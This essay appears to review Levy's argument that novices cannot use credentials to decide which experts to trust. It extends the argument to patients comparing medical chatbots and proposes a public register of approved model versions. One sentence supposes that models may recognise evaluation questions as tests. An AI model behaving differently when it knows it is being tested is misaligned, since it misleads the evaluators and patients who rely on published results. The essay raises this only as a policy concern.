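In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) doubts that credentials, or any of Goldman's other sources of evidence, can help a novice who really doesn't know whom to trust, because using them well takes expertise she lacks. A car owner, for example, can tell that her new brake pads work, but not that she needed them. Judging whether scientists agree too readily takes detailed knowledge of their field, since they routinely and legitimately rely on one another. In lasting disputes, both sides have excellent credentials. Those who denied climate change could point to Frederick Seitz, a former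 president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Levy thinks a novice's verdict on such a dispute is at least as unreliable as that of an expert judging outside her field.

Levy accepts that people use these criteria, but says they use them to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts a university will trust its graduates. Someone who trusts an unreliable institution can check credentials just as carefully and end up believing the wrong people. He therefore recommends changing people's surroundings so that the signs of trustworthiness match reliability better. When cities grew and buyers no longer knew their sellers, governments and trade associations found new ways to vouch for goods. Levy thinks people now need something similar for information.

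Levy's argument is most convincing for disputes that continue among qualified experts. Most patients have an easier question, such as whether the person offering to operate on them is a surgeon, which they can answer by checking a register. Levy grants that the criteria filter out some bad sources and that "trust well" may not be very useful advice. But extending trust can be reasonable when a novice has some independent evidence for the trust she starts with. For example, a novice who can't judge aircraft design can still see that planes approved by regulators very rarely crash.

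Choosing among AI systems is closer to Levy's hard case. Suppose two chatbots disagree about whether a patient should stop taking a drug, and each developer has published a long system card with high scores. To compare the chatbots, the patient would need to know which tests resemble her question and whether the models recognised them as tests. Outside evaluators don't solve her problem, because she would then have to judge the evaluators. She also has no register to consult and few years of experience with approved chatbots.

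A patient who trusts a hospital can reasonably extend that trust to a model the hospital has chosen if the hospital tested the model on its own patients, but not if it relied only on the seller's marketing. A public register would help more people. For each version of a model, it could list the approved uses, the results for different kinds of patient, who did the testing and who paid for it, who is liable for errors, and whether anyone has withdrawn approval. A patient would only have to look up the version she was using, as she can look up a surgeon.

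Developers might respond by setting up friendlier registers. Levy notes that the groups that spread doubt about climate science created parallel institutions and prizes. A government could weaken such imitations by forbidding developers to market a model for medical advice unless it is on the official register, much as it forbids people to practise medicine without a licence.
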